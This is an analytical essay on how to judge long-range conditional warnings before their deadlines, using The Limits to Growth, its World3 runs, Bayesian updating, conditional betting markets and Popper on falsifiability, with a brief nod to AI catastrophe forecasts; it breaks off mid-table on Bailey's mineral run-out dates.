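# Judging Long-Range Conditional Warnings Before Their Time Is Up: Limits to Growth and AI Catastrophe Forecasts

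## What Limits to Growth projected, and how firmly

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a book for general readers about how long population and industry can keep growing on a finite planet. They used World3, a computer model of the world, to project what would happen if growth continued as it had over the previous seventy years. In most of their runs, population and industry rise into the twenty-first century, peak, and then fall steeply. They also set out policies that would prevent the fall, so their warning of collapse is conditional on continued growth.

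In the best-known runs of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the turning points fall between about 2010 and 2050, but people began judging the book long before then. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner 2014) traces the first attacks to a newspaper review in 1972 and the recovery of the book's reputation to around 2000. People now judge warnings about artificial intelligence in much the same way, years before anyone can know how they turn out. Whether an early judgment is fair depends first on what the forecaster claimed and how firmly, and *The Limits to Growth* made several claims, some much more firmly than others.

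### The book and its sponsor

The Club of Rome commissioned the study. The Club grew out of an April 1968 meeting in Rome, where Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager with posts at Fiat and Olivetti, brought together thirty scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants from ten countries. By 1972 it had about seventy members, none of them in public office. At a conference in the summer of 1970, Jay Forrester, a professor at MIT, showed the group a prototype world model. Dennis Meadows then led a team of seventeen, funded by the Volkswagen Foundation, that built a fuller version.

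The book came out in March 1972. Seefried (2011) notes in *Towards The Limits to Growth?* that its title became a key concept in that decade's sense of crisis. Dartmouth Library puts its sales at more than 10 million copies in 28 languages. The equations appeared in a separate technical report, so most readers saw World3 only as graphs with time on the horizontal axis.

### How World3 works

World3 is a system dynamics model that connects population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution through about a hundred causal links. Forrester and others at MIT developed system dynamics on the premise that the circular, often delayed relationships between a system's parts shape its behaviour as much as the parts themselves do.

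Two feedback loops drive the growth. More people have more children, who become parents in turn, and more factories make more goods, including equipment for new factories. Around 1970, population was growing at 2.1 percent a year, fast enough to double in 33 years, and industrial production at 7 percent, fast enough to double in ten. Deaths and the wearing out of machinery slow this growth. The loops also affect each other. Industry supplies farms with tractors and fertilizer, but it also pollutes, and pollution lowers both harvests and life expectancy.

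*Limits to Growth* also emphasizes delays. A baby takes about 15 years to reach childbearing age, and some carcinogens take up to 20 years to show their effect. Because a growing population is young, it can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility falls below replacement. The book compares acting under such delays to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions. The driver can stay safe only by slowing down to allow for the longer delay, but an exponentially growing economy keeps accelerating. By the time the signal to stop arrives, population and capital have already passed the level the planet can sustain.

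In the standard run, the scenario with no major change in past patterns, the damage comes through the link between resources and capital. As a deposit runs down, miners dig deeper and refine poorer ore, which takes more machinery for each tonne. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, gives the figures: extraction takes 5 percent of industrial capital until nearly half the original resource has gone, and 60 percent once only a quarter remains. A simplified equation shows why that is ruinous. Let K be industrial capital, f the fraction that extraction takes, c the capital behind each unit of yearly output, s the share of output that goes into new capital, and L the average life of a machine. Then

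yearly change in K = s(1 − f)K/c − K/L

In the model, industrial capital grows as long as s(1 − f)/c is larger than 1/L, where s is the share of industrial output reinvested, f is the share of capital used to obtain resources, c is the capital needed per unit of annual output, and L is the average lifetime of capital. When f rises from 0.05 to 0.60, the same capital produces 58 percent less for other uses. Investment falls with output, so worn-out machines go unreplaced and the capital stock begins to shrink. Farms and hospitals that depend on industrial supplies decline too.

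World3 is highly aggregated. It has a single world population, one generalized resource that stands for all minerals and fuels, and one class of long-lived pollutants. It has no countries, trade balances or politics. Its differential equations have 12 state variables, or 29 including those inside the delays, according to *The World3 model revisited in Python*, a modern implementation of the 1974 version. Each simulation runs from 1900 to 2100. The modelers fitted World3 so that the first seventy years roughly match history, with population rising from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion.

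### Three runs and their dates

The book contains twelve scenarios, according to a later synopsis by Meadows, Randers and Meadows. Population and industry reach a lasting steady state in only two of them.

For its standard run, Limits to Growth assumed that human values and the workings of the world economy would stay as they had been since 1900. It also assumed that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. In the run, industry grows until extraction costs stop its growth, as just described. Population keeps rising until shortages of food and health care push up the death rate.

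The second scenario doubles the resources and changes nothing else. Industry reaches a higher level and releases more pollution than the environment can absorb. Harvests fail, the death rate jumps, and most of the extra resources are gone by the end of the run. Doubling the resources delays depletion only briefly because use grows exponentially. If use grows at a rate r, a stock that would last S years at constant use lasts ln(1 + rS)/r years. With growth of 4 percent a year, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts 76, so doubling the stock adds 16 years. World3 is more complicated than this formula but behaves similarly. In the documentation for its version of the later model, Wolfram reports that industry grows for about 20 more years when resources double and extraction technology improves.

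In the third scenario, the stabilized world, the policy changes all take effect in 1975. Couples have perfect birth control and want two children on average, and industrial output per person stays near its 1975 level. Recycling and cleaner production cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter of their 1970 levels. Spending shifts from goods to services and food, farmers protect their soil, and machines last longer. Population still rises for some decades because of its age structure, then levels off. In a stricter variant, where births equal deaths from 1975 and investment only replaces worn-out capital from 1990, the average person has more than twice as much food as in 1970 and about half the average American income of that time.

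The graphs in *The Limits to Growth* have no vertical scales and a deliberately vague time axis, so the peak years can only be read from them approximately. Kimble (2006), in *Limits to growth*, read the peak years off the printed curves for an Australian website on peak oil. Those years look more exact than the graphs allow and could easily be off by several years in either direction. Turner (2014) gave rounder dates for the standard run.

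| Run | Food per person peaks | Industrial output per person peaks | Population peaks | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 2008 (Kimble) | 2010 (Kimble); about 2015 (Turner) | 2050 (Kimble); about 2030 (Turner) | Cost of extracting resources |
| Doubled resources | 2015 (Kimble) | 2028 (Kimble) | 2041 (Kimble) | Pollution |
| Stabilized world | No collapse by 2100 | Held near the 1975 level | Levels off | Policies from 1975 |

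The twenty-year disagreement over when population peaks in the standard run makes it hard to hold the book to a date. An article on Resilience, a website about energy and the environment, supports the later reading and puts the peak soon after mid-century. Part of the gap may come from differences between versions of the model. Turner's 2008 comparison used graphs from a 1974 edition, and the 1974 version of World3 differs slightly from the original in its parameters and structure. People who re-run the model today get the earlier date. In *World3 model implementations* (2024), a guide to running the model on a home computer, rapid decline begins around 2030 in the standard run and around 2050 with doubled resources.

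On Kimble's reading, doubling the resources delays the peak in industrial output by 18 years but makes population peak nine years earlier, because pollution kills faster than scarcity does. Nine years is close to the method's error, so the order of the two population peaks is uncertain. Even so, the two readings together undercut a natural test of the book, which treats a later industrial peak as a sign that the whole crisis has been delayed.

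### What collapse means

In these runs, collapse is a steep and lasting fall in industrial output, food per person and then population. Turner describes living standards falling faster than they ever rose, to roughly the level of the early twentieth century, and the population shrinking by about half a billion per decade from around 2030. At that pace, there would be 3.5 billion fewer people by 2100. This would be a catastrophe of unprecedented scale but not extinction, since billions of people would still be alive.

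The collapse has no single date. In Turner's dating, industrial output per person starts to fall around 2015, the death rate starts to rise around 2020 and population starts to fall around 2030. The date of collapse can therefore differ by fifteen years, or forty on Kimble's reading, depending on whether collapse means shrinking industry or shrinking population. Because the graph shows industrial output per person, total output could keep rising for some time after the plotted peak while population was still growing.

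Limits to Growth is vague about how a collapse would look to people living through it. It says the collapse might be sudden or gradual, and might reach different regions at different times. If food ran short first, poor countries would lose the most people, and if minerals did, industrial countries would suffer most. In a commentary at the back of the book, the Club of Rome's executive committee expected the trouble to appear first as local crises. The onset of a collapse would therefore be hard to recognize, since a regional famine or a long recession could be either the start of one or an ordinary disaster.

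### What the authors stood behind

Limits to Growth puts the least weight on its curves. It says of the standard run that "the exact timing of these events is not meaningful," and some thirty pages earlier it says that the model's output is not meaningful in terms of exact predictions. It lists world food production in 2015 among the things it could not forecast. It uses a ball thrown straight up to explain the difference between predicting general behaviour and predicting exact values. Anyone can say that the ball will slow, turn and fall, but saying how high it will go or when it will land takes exact knowledge of the throw and the wind. World3 was meant for the first kind of question, about what the book calls the behaviour mode, the general shape of a path over time.

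The peaks in the table are therefore a poor test of the projections. As of late 2026, the dates of the standard run's peaks in food and industrial output per person have passed, the doubled-resources run's industrial peak is about two years away, and population peaks later still in both runs. Missing any of these dates by a decade would not contradict what *Limits to Growth* said about timing. But it also said that it used the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case and left out wars and epidemics, so that growth lasts longer in the model than it probably could in reality. If so, the plotted peaks should be too late rather than too early. Growth that continued well past them would count against this claim, even if it did not contradict the general shape of the projections. The Club's commentary already weakens the claim somewhat by conceding that new discoveries of raw materials might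 extend supplies by several decades.

A few of the book's figures for specific dates do not come from World3. In its opening chapter, Limits to Growth expected about 7 billion people around the year 2000, barring a sharp rise in mortality, and ruled out any levelling of population before then. Population did keep growing, but it was about 6.1 billion in 2000, so the figure was some 15 percent too high. The book also expected population to quadruple within sixty years, to more than 14 billion around 2030, if mortality kept falling and efforts to lower fertility were no more successful than before. Today there are a little over 8 billion people, because fertility fell a great deal.

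*Limits to Growth* is much firmer about the behaviour mode. It describes the basic mode of the world system as "exponential growth of population and capital, followed by collapse", and says this conclusion appears justified under all the assumptions tested. With practically unlimited resources, pollution ends growth. With strict pollution control as well, the world runs out of farmland. If the yield of that land is also doubled, industry expands so much that pollution returns despite the controls. Perfect birth control in place of the higher yields delays the food crisis by a decade or two. With all four remedies together, soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution arrive at the same time, still before 2100.

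"All the assumptions" covers less than it seems to, however. The sentence comes at the end of the tests of technology, before the chapter on stabilization, and *Limits to Growth* immediately adds that every run up to that point tacitly assumes nobody deliberately limits the growth of population or capital. The next chapter drops that assumption and shows that collapse can be avoided. *Limits to Growth* claims that technology alone cannot save a society committed to growth. It bases this claim on the structure of the feedback loops, and holds that even large changes in the input numbers might affect when a collapse happens but not whether it does.

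*Limits to Growth* attaches hardly any date to its warning. At most, its model runs imply that growth will end before 2100, so a world still growing in 2050 would not refute it. For most of the century, the practical way to challenge the warning is to examine the model and ask whether collapse follows from reasonable assumptions.

On the same page, *Limits to Growth* states that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction" and that the real world should not be expected to behave like any of the graphs, least of all in the collapse. It says that any validity the model has extends only to the point where growth ends and collapse begins, because World3 assumes that attitudes to family size and the balance between goods, services and food will stay as they were during growth. This reasoning is sensible, since people would surely revise both once incomes began to fall.

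Taken literally, this disclaimer withdraws the falling half of every curve. It may even withdraw the standard run's population peak, which comes 15 to 40 years after industrial output per person starts to fall, because *Limits to Growth* does not say which peak marks the end of growth. The disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with a behaviour mode whose second half is collapse. The most the book can consistently claim is that a growing world reaches its peak with resources depleted and delayed effects still to come, so that some decline is hard to avoid. The book acknowledges having no model of how deep that decline would go or whether people would adapt and halt it.

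Of the three conclusions at the front of Limits to Growth, only the first, the main one, has a deadline. It says that if present trends in population, industrialization, pollution, food production and resource depletion continue unchanged, growth will reach its limits "sometime within the next one hundred years", which means by 2072. The most probable result, it adds, is a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. The book therefore makes a firmer claim about growth reaching its limits than about the decline, which it calls only probable. If growth reached physical limits in 2060 and then levelled off, the first claim would be true even though the projected decline had not happened.

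*Limits to Growth* states its deadline with varying confidence. Beside the standard run, Meadows and colleagues say "with some confidence" that growth will "certainly" stop within the century if there is no major change in the system. By the end of the last chapter, they only "suspect" that it cannot go on for another hundred years. The Club of Rome's current summary of the book is looser still, saying that the earth probably cannot support present rates of growth "much beyond the year 2100, if that long". A reader who starts from the summary will wait three decades longer before calling the warning wrong than one who starts from the book. The book's numbered conclusion is the better text to judge the warning by, because Meadows and colleagues chose its wording to state their findings.

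The two remaining conclusions are that people could still alter these trends and reach a stable state, and that their chances were better the sooner they began. *Limits to Growth* tests the effect of delay by starting the stabilizing policies in 2000 instead of 1975. During the 25-year delay, the model world uses about as many resources as the stabilized world does in 125 years, and shortages of food and resources follow before 2100. Governments did not adopt the policies in either year, so there is no real-world test of whether starting in 1975 would have worked, and only the model supports the claim that the collapse was avoidable.

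## How a conditional warning can be wrong

Whether a world without collapse counts against *The Limits to Growth* depends on whether the book predicted collapse or projected it. A prediction is a claim that something will happen, while a projection is a claim only that it follows from certain assumptions, and someone can make one without a view on whether those assumptions will hold. If growth ends peacefully for some unrelated reason, a prediction of collapse turns out wrong, but a projection of collapse under continued growth may still have been right.

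### Projections and predictions

Demographers began to insist on this difference after a public failure, which Nathan Keyfitz (1984) dates to the 1940s in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*. Until then, official agencies had published figures for future population without much care over what to call them. Then the birth rate rose unexpectedly, and the figures proved badly wrong. Demand was too strong for the agencies to stop publishing, but it would have been disastrous if the public had come to distrust their censuses as well. So they began to call the figures projections, meaning that they had worked out the results of stated assumptions without committing to them, and this protected them from blame.

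Users ignored the label, reasoning that a census office would not publish numbers it thought useless and must have chosen its assumptions because they were realistic. Keyfitz calls this arrangement a useful fiction, since it protected the agencies and gave the public its forecasts. By 1982 the United Nations had largely dropped the fiction and described its middle projection as the more likely course. The US Census Bureau still presented its figures only as the result of assumptions, such as a constant net immigration of 450,000 a year.

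In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, Keyfitz (1982) judges official projections as if they were predictions, which he calls forecasts. He adds that the conditions often serve no purpose, because agencies state their assumptions vaguely or leave them out, so nobody can redo the arithmetic. Agencies also publish high and low variants without saying how likely the truth is to fall between them.

Keyfitz's complaint about how people use projections applies to World3, because a scenario with a name like "standard run", or later "business as usual", looks like the future its makers expect. His complaint about missing assumptions does not apply, since World3's equations are public and people still re-run the model. He also aimed that complaint at official demographers and set "world modelers" aside.

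Climate scientists face the same problem and have more explicit rules for it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state (wording reproduced in a California regulator's glossary, the CPUC's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms*). A climate projection is a model's simulated response to a scenario of future emissions. The scenario rests on assumptions about society and technology that "may or may not be realized", in the IPCC wording reproduced under *climate projection* in the terminology database Loterre. A projection becomes a prediction when someone calls it "most likely", according to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a guide for users of its data.

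The IPCC also uses baseline scenarios, which closely resemble the standard run. They assume no climate policies beyond those already in force or in law, and the IPCC (2014) glossary calls them "counterfactual constructions" that show what emissions would be without further effort. By these standards, *Limits to Growth* falls somewhere in between. It predicted what growth would probably lead to but did not say how likely growth was to continue. Readers need both to decide how much to worry, so it is understandable if they supply the missing likelihood themselves.

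Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, thought scientific predictions were normally conditional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, he contrasted predictions of the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place" with unconditional prophecies of the form "Y will take place". A scientist can derive the prophecy from the prediction only by adding that X holds. Astronomers can do this for eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Popper held that modern society is not such a system, so nobody can prophesy its long-run course this way.

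On this view, Meadows and colleagues were right to make their warning conditional. Two of Popper's other arguments are less favourable to them. One is that a trend, unlike a scientific law, can reverse when the circumstances behind it change. The other is that no society can predict what it will later discover. *Limits to Growth* includes the growth trends in its condition, so a reversal would not refute the warning. But the links inside World3, such as the amount of capital it takes to extract a tonne from a depleted deposit, also depend on future discoveries. If those links only describe what happened in the seventy years before 1970, the projection can fail even though its condition holds.

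### Which part of the warning a critic disputes

A formula from elementary probability keeps these disputes apart:

P(outcome) = P(condition) × P(outcome | condition) + P(no condition) × P(outcome | no condition)

The vertical bar means "given". Here the condition is that the world goes on growing without deliberate limits, and the outcome is a collapse before 2100. The warning is that P(outcome | condition) is high. The accompanying advice to limit growth assumes that P(outcome | no condition) is much lower. The invented numbers below show how four people might fill in the formula.

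| View | Growth continues | Collapse if it does | Collapse if it does not | Collapse overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the warning and expects growth | 60% | 80% | 10% | 52% |
| Expects growth to slow | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| Trusts technology | 60% | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| Thinks it is too late | 60% | 80% | 70% | 76% |

Someone who expects growth to slow, perhaps because families are getting smaller, thinks collapse is unlikely but can still accept the warning. Someone who trusts technology expects miners, farmers and engineers to keep finding substitutes fast enough for growth to continue safely, and so rejects the warning itself, because they think P(outcome | condition) is low. A critic needs an argument of this second kind to show that *Limits to Growth* was wrong rather than unnecessary.

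The fatalist, who thinks it is too late, accepts the warning but rejects the advice to limit growth. Limiting growth cuts the risk of collapse by 70 percentage points in the first two rows of the table, but by only 10 in the last two. The technological optimist and the fatalist therefore agree that limiting growth would hardly matter, even though their overall forecasts are the furthest apart in the table.

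Some critics argue directly that P(outcome), the left-hand side of the formula, is low, for instance because people have often predicted doom and it has not come. That record may be a reasonable ground for a low P(outcome), but it is little help to a government because it does not show whether the danger was imaginary or whether people kept avoiding it by changing course.

The formula can also mislead when used as a guide to policy. P(outcome | no condition) is the chance of collapse in the possible futures where growth slows for any reason, which may differ from the chance of collapse if governments step in to slow it. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay criticizing the use of betting markets to choose policies, gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of it tend to be richer, thinner and healthier, so bettors should give them a lower risk of death even if vitamin D does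 nothing. Similarly, a world that managed to limit its growth would probably be well governed and might have escaped collapse anyway. The World3 modelers avoided this problem by changing the policies in the model and leaving its other rules alone. Their results therefore estimate the effect of the policies, but the accuracy of those estimates depends on the accuracy of the model.

### Whether the condition held

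The warning is about what happens if growth continues, so a reader judging it first needs to know whether growth continued and, if not, why. The verdict depends on the answer, as follows.

| Case | If no collapse has come | If a collapse has come |
|---|---|---|
| Condition held, time expired | The warning was wrong, or the world was very lucky | The warning was right, if the collapse came about in the way projected |
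| Condition held, time still running | Belief should fall, by an amount that depends on the dates expected | The warning was right early, with the same proviso |
| Condition failed by luck | No verdict on the warning | No support for the warning; slower growth did not prevent collapse |
| Condition removed because people heeded the warning | No verdict without evidence of what would have happened otherwise | The remedy failed or came too late |

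If a warning was stated as a probability, we can't be certain whether it was wrong even after its deadline has passed. Suppose a defender of the warning puts the chance of collapse under continued growth at 80 percent and a critic puts it at 20 percent. If growth continues to the deadline without collapse, the odds shift toward the critic by a factor of four, because the critic gave that outcome an 80 percent chance and the defender only 20 percent. That is strong evidence against the defender's estimate, but it doesn't strictly refute it, and the experiment can't be repeated.

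Judging a warning wrong also requires some agreement about what happened. Keyfitz chose to study population forecasts because a census settles them. He notes that it is hard to know which of Max Weber's statements on bureaucracy or Karl Marx's on class struggle were forecasts, and harder still to decide what happened afterwards. A fall in industrial output per person can be checked nearly as easily as a population forecast, but it is much harder to agree on whether a "collapse", as a newspaper reader understands the word, has occurred.

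The third row covers a slowdown that was not a response to the warning. For example, people may have fewer children because they live in cities and their daughters go to school. If that ends growth and no collapse follows, whoever foresaw the slowdown deserves credit for a good estimate of P(condition). The episode does not show whether continued growth would have led to collapse.

Whether the condition has ended depends on how it is read. World population now grows less than half as fast as it did around 1970, so on a literal reading of the book's main conclusion, one of the trends in its condition has already changed. But in World3, birth rates fall as incomes rise, so the standard run already includes slower population growth. A defender of the standard run can therefore attribute the absence of collapse to slower population growth only if growth has slowed more than the model produces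 on its own.

A warning can change people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. The sociologist Robert Merton calls this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), and others call it self-defeating. His main subject is the opposite case, and he imagines a sound bank in 1932 that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Neither effect is possible in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

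Merton complains that the person who spread the bank rumour will cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right. A warner who takes credit for preventing a disaster can make a similar mistake. In both cases, events could look the same whether the original claim was true or false. If a village evacuates and the volcano stays quiet, the evacuation saved nobody, even if it was sensible. To credit a heeded warning with preventing harm, one has to show that people acted because of it and that the harm would have occurred if they had not.

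Another of Merton's examples shows what such evidence could look like. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking by leaving Black workers few other ways to get a job. He pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had admitted Black workers. He could compare industries that acted on the belief with industries that had given it up. Some environmental warnings allow such a comparison, but a warning about the world economy does not, because there is only one world economy.

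Keyfitz doubted that self-defeating forecasts had any place in the study of population, if only because nobody knew for certain what drives its growth and decline. His doubt is a reason to be wary of the claim that the warnings of the 1970s caused birth rates to fall. The claim may be partly true, but it needs evidence beyond the fact that the warnings came first.

### Why forecasting contests cancel some questions

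When a condition fails, people who score forecasts for a living, or bet on them, usually cancel the question. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), an announcement by the forecasting website Metaculus, gives an example about Alphabet, the owner of Google. Forecasters put the chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025 at 56 percent if the rival search engine Bing had 5 percent of the market by March 2024, and at 44 percent if it did not. If Bing did not reach 5 percent in time, Metaculus would discard the first forecast and score the second, even if Alphabet's value did fall.

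Conditional betting markets follow the same rule. In *Policy Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson describes bets on whether the United States would go to war if Clinton won an election. If Clinton lost, the market would cancel the bets.

A conditional warning whose condition is never met should count as neither right nor wrong. In formal logic it would count as right, because "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. Suppose a condition has a 10 percent chance of being met, and the outcome would then have a 20 percent chance. A bet that the if-then statement is true in this logical sense wins 92 percent of the time, since it loses only when the condition is met and the outcome fails to occur (80 percent of 10 percent). Anyone could build a strong record under that rule by attaching wild outcomes to unlikely conditions. A bet that the condition and the outcome will both occur wins only 2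 percent of the time, so scoring forecasts that way would make a good conditional forecast look absurd.

Cancelling the bet removes the problem. Let a bettor risk an amount a to win an amount b, with a refund if the condition fails. The average gain is

P(condition) × [P(outcome | condition) × b − (1 − P(outcome | condition)) × a]

This is zero when P(outcome | condition) = a/(a + b), however likely the condition is. The fair odds therefore depend only on that conditional probability. Under this rule, the end of growth would count as neither a success nor a failure for *Limits to Growth*.

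The drawback is that warnings people heed are never scored. The law review article *Information Markets* addresses this problem for government agencies that consult a betting market before adopting a policy. If the market predicts harm and the agency drops the policy, there are no effects to settle the bets by. The article proposes paying bettors the market price from before the agency's decision. That gives them a reason to take part, but the payment reflects what other bettors thought, and nobody finds out whether the policy would have been harmful.

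### How belief should fall while time is running

Most of the argument over *Limits to Growth* concerns the second row of the table of cases, where growth has continued and the deadline is still ahead. Each year without a collapse gives some evidence about whether the warning is right, though people often treat the remaining time as a reason to withhold judgment altogether. A simple example shows how much evidence each year gives.

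Suppose that in 1972 someone gave the warning a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, collapse is certain to come as long as growth continues, at a date that follows a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 15 years. That puts about two chances in three between 2015 and 2045. If the warning is false, no collapse comes. Growth continues throughout. Let S be the chance, assuming the warning is true, that the collapse has still not arrived by a given year. Bayes' rule then gives

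belief in the warning = 0.5 × S / (0.5 × S + 0.5) = S / (1 + S)

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for someone who from the start expected a date around 2050.

| Year, with no collapse so far | S for a date around 2030 | Belief, date around 2030 | Belief, date around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 98% | 49% | 50% |
| 2015 | 84% | 46% | 50% |
| 2026 | 61% | 38% | 49% |
| 2045 | 16% | 14% | 39% |
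| 2060 | 2% | 2% | 20% |

By 2000, twenty-eight years without a collapse had lowered belief by only one percentage point. The lack of a collapse was therefore very weak evidence for dismissing the book by then, though people may have had other reasons to do so. By 2026 the drop is 12 points, which is noticeable but far from decisive. Most of the evidence arrives in the following two decades, and if there is still no collapse by 2060, little belief remains.

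The starting probability also matters. Someone who began at 90 percent would still be at 84 percent in 2026, and someone who began at 10 percent would be at 6 percent. They would remain almost as far apart as before, even though they agree on every fact and how to weigh it. By 2060 they would be at 17 percent and under 1 percent. This may partly explain why the dispute over *Limits to Growth* has lasted so long, because until recently the passage of time gave neither side much reason to change its mind.

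The calculation also depends on whether the condition still holds. If growth had stopped in 2010 for unrelated reasons, the quiet years after that would not be evidence either way, and belief would stay at its 2010 level of 48 percent.

Suppose that in 2026 the warner announces that the collapse was really due around 2050. Anyone who simply switches to the last column raises their belief from 38 percent to 49 percent, which reverses nearly all of the decline from the quiet years. The warner can do this again later. If the central date always stays 20 years ahead, belief remains at 48 percent. Widening the spread of dates after the fact has a similar effect.

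Changing one's mind about a date can be legitimate. Someone unsure in 1972 might have divided their belief evenly between the two dates. By 2026, their probability for the later date, assuming the warning is true, should have risen from 50 percent to 61 percent. But their overall belief in the warning would have fallen to 44 percent, and would keep falling, to 28 percent in 2045 and 12 percent in 2060. A warner who moves the date in response to events but stays just as confident in the warning has ignored evidence that should have lowered that confidence.

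### Early signs and the charge of unfalsifiability

There is more to go on than the absence of a collapse, since half a century of figures on population, food, industry and resources has come in. An early indicator of this kind can count before the deadline, but only if people who held rival views expected different values of it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × P(indicator | warning true) / P(indicator | warning false)

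Suppose belief in the warning starts at the 2026 figure of 38 percent, or odds of about 0.6 to 1. If the observed value was 80 percent likely under both the warning and the rival view, belief stays at 38 percent, however closely the figures match. If it was 80 percent likely under the warning but 40 percent likely under the rival, the odds double and belief rises to 55 percent.

This rules out much apparent confirmation. In the standard run, population and industrial output rise for decades before they fall. Simple trend extrapolation, which assumes growth continues at past rates, also has them rising. Data from the years of growth can show that one of the two got the pace of growth wrong, but a good match in those years isn't evidence of a coming collapse. A lasting fall in industrial output per person would fit the standard run and not the extrapolation. Other explanations, such as a long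 depression with financial causes, would also fit that fall unless it came with the soaring extraction costs that cause it in World3.

Popper (1962) recalls meeting the same mistake in psychology. Alfred Adler explained a new case with great assurance, which he justified by his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this case the experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the light of the theory and then counted it as further support. Any conceivable case could be interpreted that way, so the cases' fit with the theory was very little evidence for it.

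Critics can make the same charge against conditional warnings. When no collapse comes, a defender can reply that growth has slowed, that people listened, or that the date was always approximate. Because a defender can always give one of these replies, nothing that happens could count against the warning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, Popper held that scientific theories lead to predictions that future observations might show to be false.

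A conditional warning becomes untestable when the warner decides only afterwards whether the condition held, whether people heeded the warning and what date was meant. A claim can be conditional and still testable, since on Popper's own account most scientific predictions are conditional. A distant deadline makes a claim slow to test, not untestable, but the delay can still do harm. Keyfitz observes that demographers learn how their forecasts did after 20 or 30 years, about the length of a career, and he expects people to forecast less responsibly when their errors come to light so late.

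A theory can be rescued honestly if the explanation for its failure exposes it to a new and demanding test. Popper liked to cite an example from astronomy. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory gave it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet must be. Astronomers could look there at once, and they found Neptune. Moving a predicted collapse from 2030 to 2050 adds no such test unless the warner also names something that should look different in the meantime.

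To escape the charge, a warner has to say beforehand how to measure the condition and the outcome, so that others can tell, for instance, when growth has slowed enough to cancel the warning. The warner also has to give a range of dates around the central estimate, and a last year after which they will concede that the warning was wrong. If they want the warning judged before then, they should give at least one early indicator for which a named rival view implies a different value. A warner who may later want to claim that people listened should also say in advance which actions would count as listening.

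*Limits to Growth* meets these demands in part. It names its trends and sets a deadline, and its stabilized world scenario gives a fair idea of what heeding the warning would involve. It does not say how far a trend must bend before the condition no longer holds, or how large a fall in population and industry would count as the decline it warns of. Defenders can use these gaps to put off an unfavourable verdict, and critics can use them to read into the book an earlier date or a more definite claim than it contains.

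## Verdicts from the text: what the book was said to have predicted

Since the 1970s, critics have misread *The Limits to Growth* as predicting that the world would run out of oil, gold and other minerals, mostly before 2000. This is the best-known charge against the book, and its dates come from Table 4 in the second chapter.

### What Table 4 measures

Table 4 covers nineteen minerals and fuels. For each one, Meadows and colleagues took the known reserves, the yearly use and the projected growth of that use from the US Bureau of Mines, and calculated three estimates of how long it would last. The static reserve index is the number of years the known reserves would last at the current rate of use. The exponential index is the number of years they would last if use kept growing at the projected rate. The last column recalculates the exponential index with five times the known reserves, to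 allow for discoveries.

The exponential index uses the formula given earlier for a stock under growing use. It comes from setting total use after t years, U(e^(rt) − 1)/r, equal to the reserves, sU, where U is the initial yearly use, r its growth rate and s the static index:

exponential index = ln(rs + 1)/r

Copper had a static index (s) of 36 years, and its use was growing by 4.6 percent a year (r). So rs is about 1.66, the natural logarithm of rs + 1 is 0.98, and dividing that by 0.046 gives 21 years. With five times the reserves, s becomes 180 and the copper lasts 48 years, little more than twice as long.

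Adding 21 years to 1970 gives 1991 as the year copper would run out, but that date follows only if copper use grew by 4.6 percent every year and nobody found any more ore worth mining. Turner explains that known reserves are roughly the deposits that people have already found and can extract at a profit with present methods. These reserves usually grow as prospectors search and methods improve.

A resource's reserve lifetime can be far from the time it actually takes to run out. According to an article in the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat, the world had enough oil in 1980 to last 30 years at that year's rate of use. It has since used all of that oil and 80 percent more, and about 50 years' supply remains at today's higher rate. It would be odd to read the new figure as a forecast that oil will run out in the 2070s.

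Meadows and colleagues warned that actual availability would depend on factors "much more complicated" than either index could express. Their example was chromium, which had a static index of 420 years and an exponential index of 95. In a separate computer model, the price of chromium rose as the good ore ran out, so users economized and switched to other metals. Mining in the model lasted 125 years and stopped when the remaining chromium, about 5 percent, cost too much to extract.

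### How the lifetimes became forecasts

The first critics were three economists, Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross, who reviewed the book for the *New York Times* in April 1972. Turner quotes them as saying the book claimed that world reserves of silver, tungsten, mercury and other vital materials "are exhausted within 40 years". He objects that the book clearly credits this to the Bureau of Mines. He is only partly right, because the Bureau supplied the data but Meadows and colleagues divided reserves by annual consumption to get the static indices. These are 16 years for silver, 40 for tungsten and 13 for mercury, so the reviewers had the arithmetic right, but they left out that the figures covered only reserves known at the time.

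The science writer Ronald Bailey made the lasting version of the charge in *Forbes* in 1989, writing that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted the world would run out of eight minerals between 1981 and 1993 if growth continued at 1972 rates. The table below lists his years beside the three indices, which the energy blog MasterResource has transcribed.

| Mineral | Static index (years) | Exponential index (years) | With five times the reserves (years) | Bailey's run-out year |
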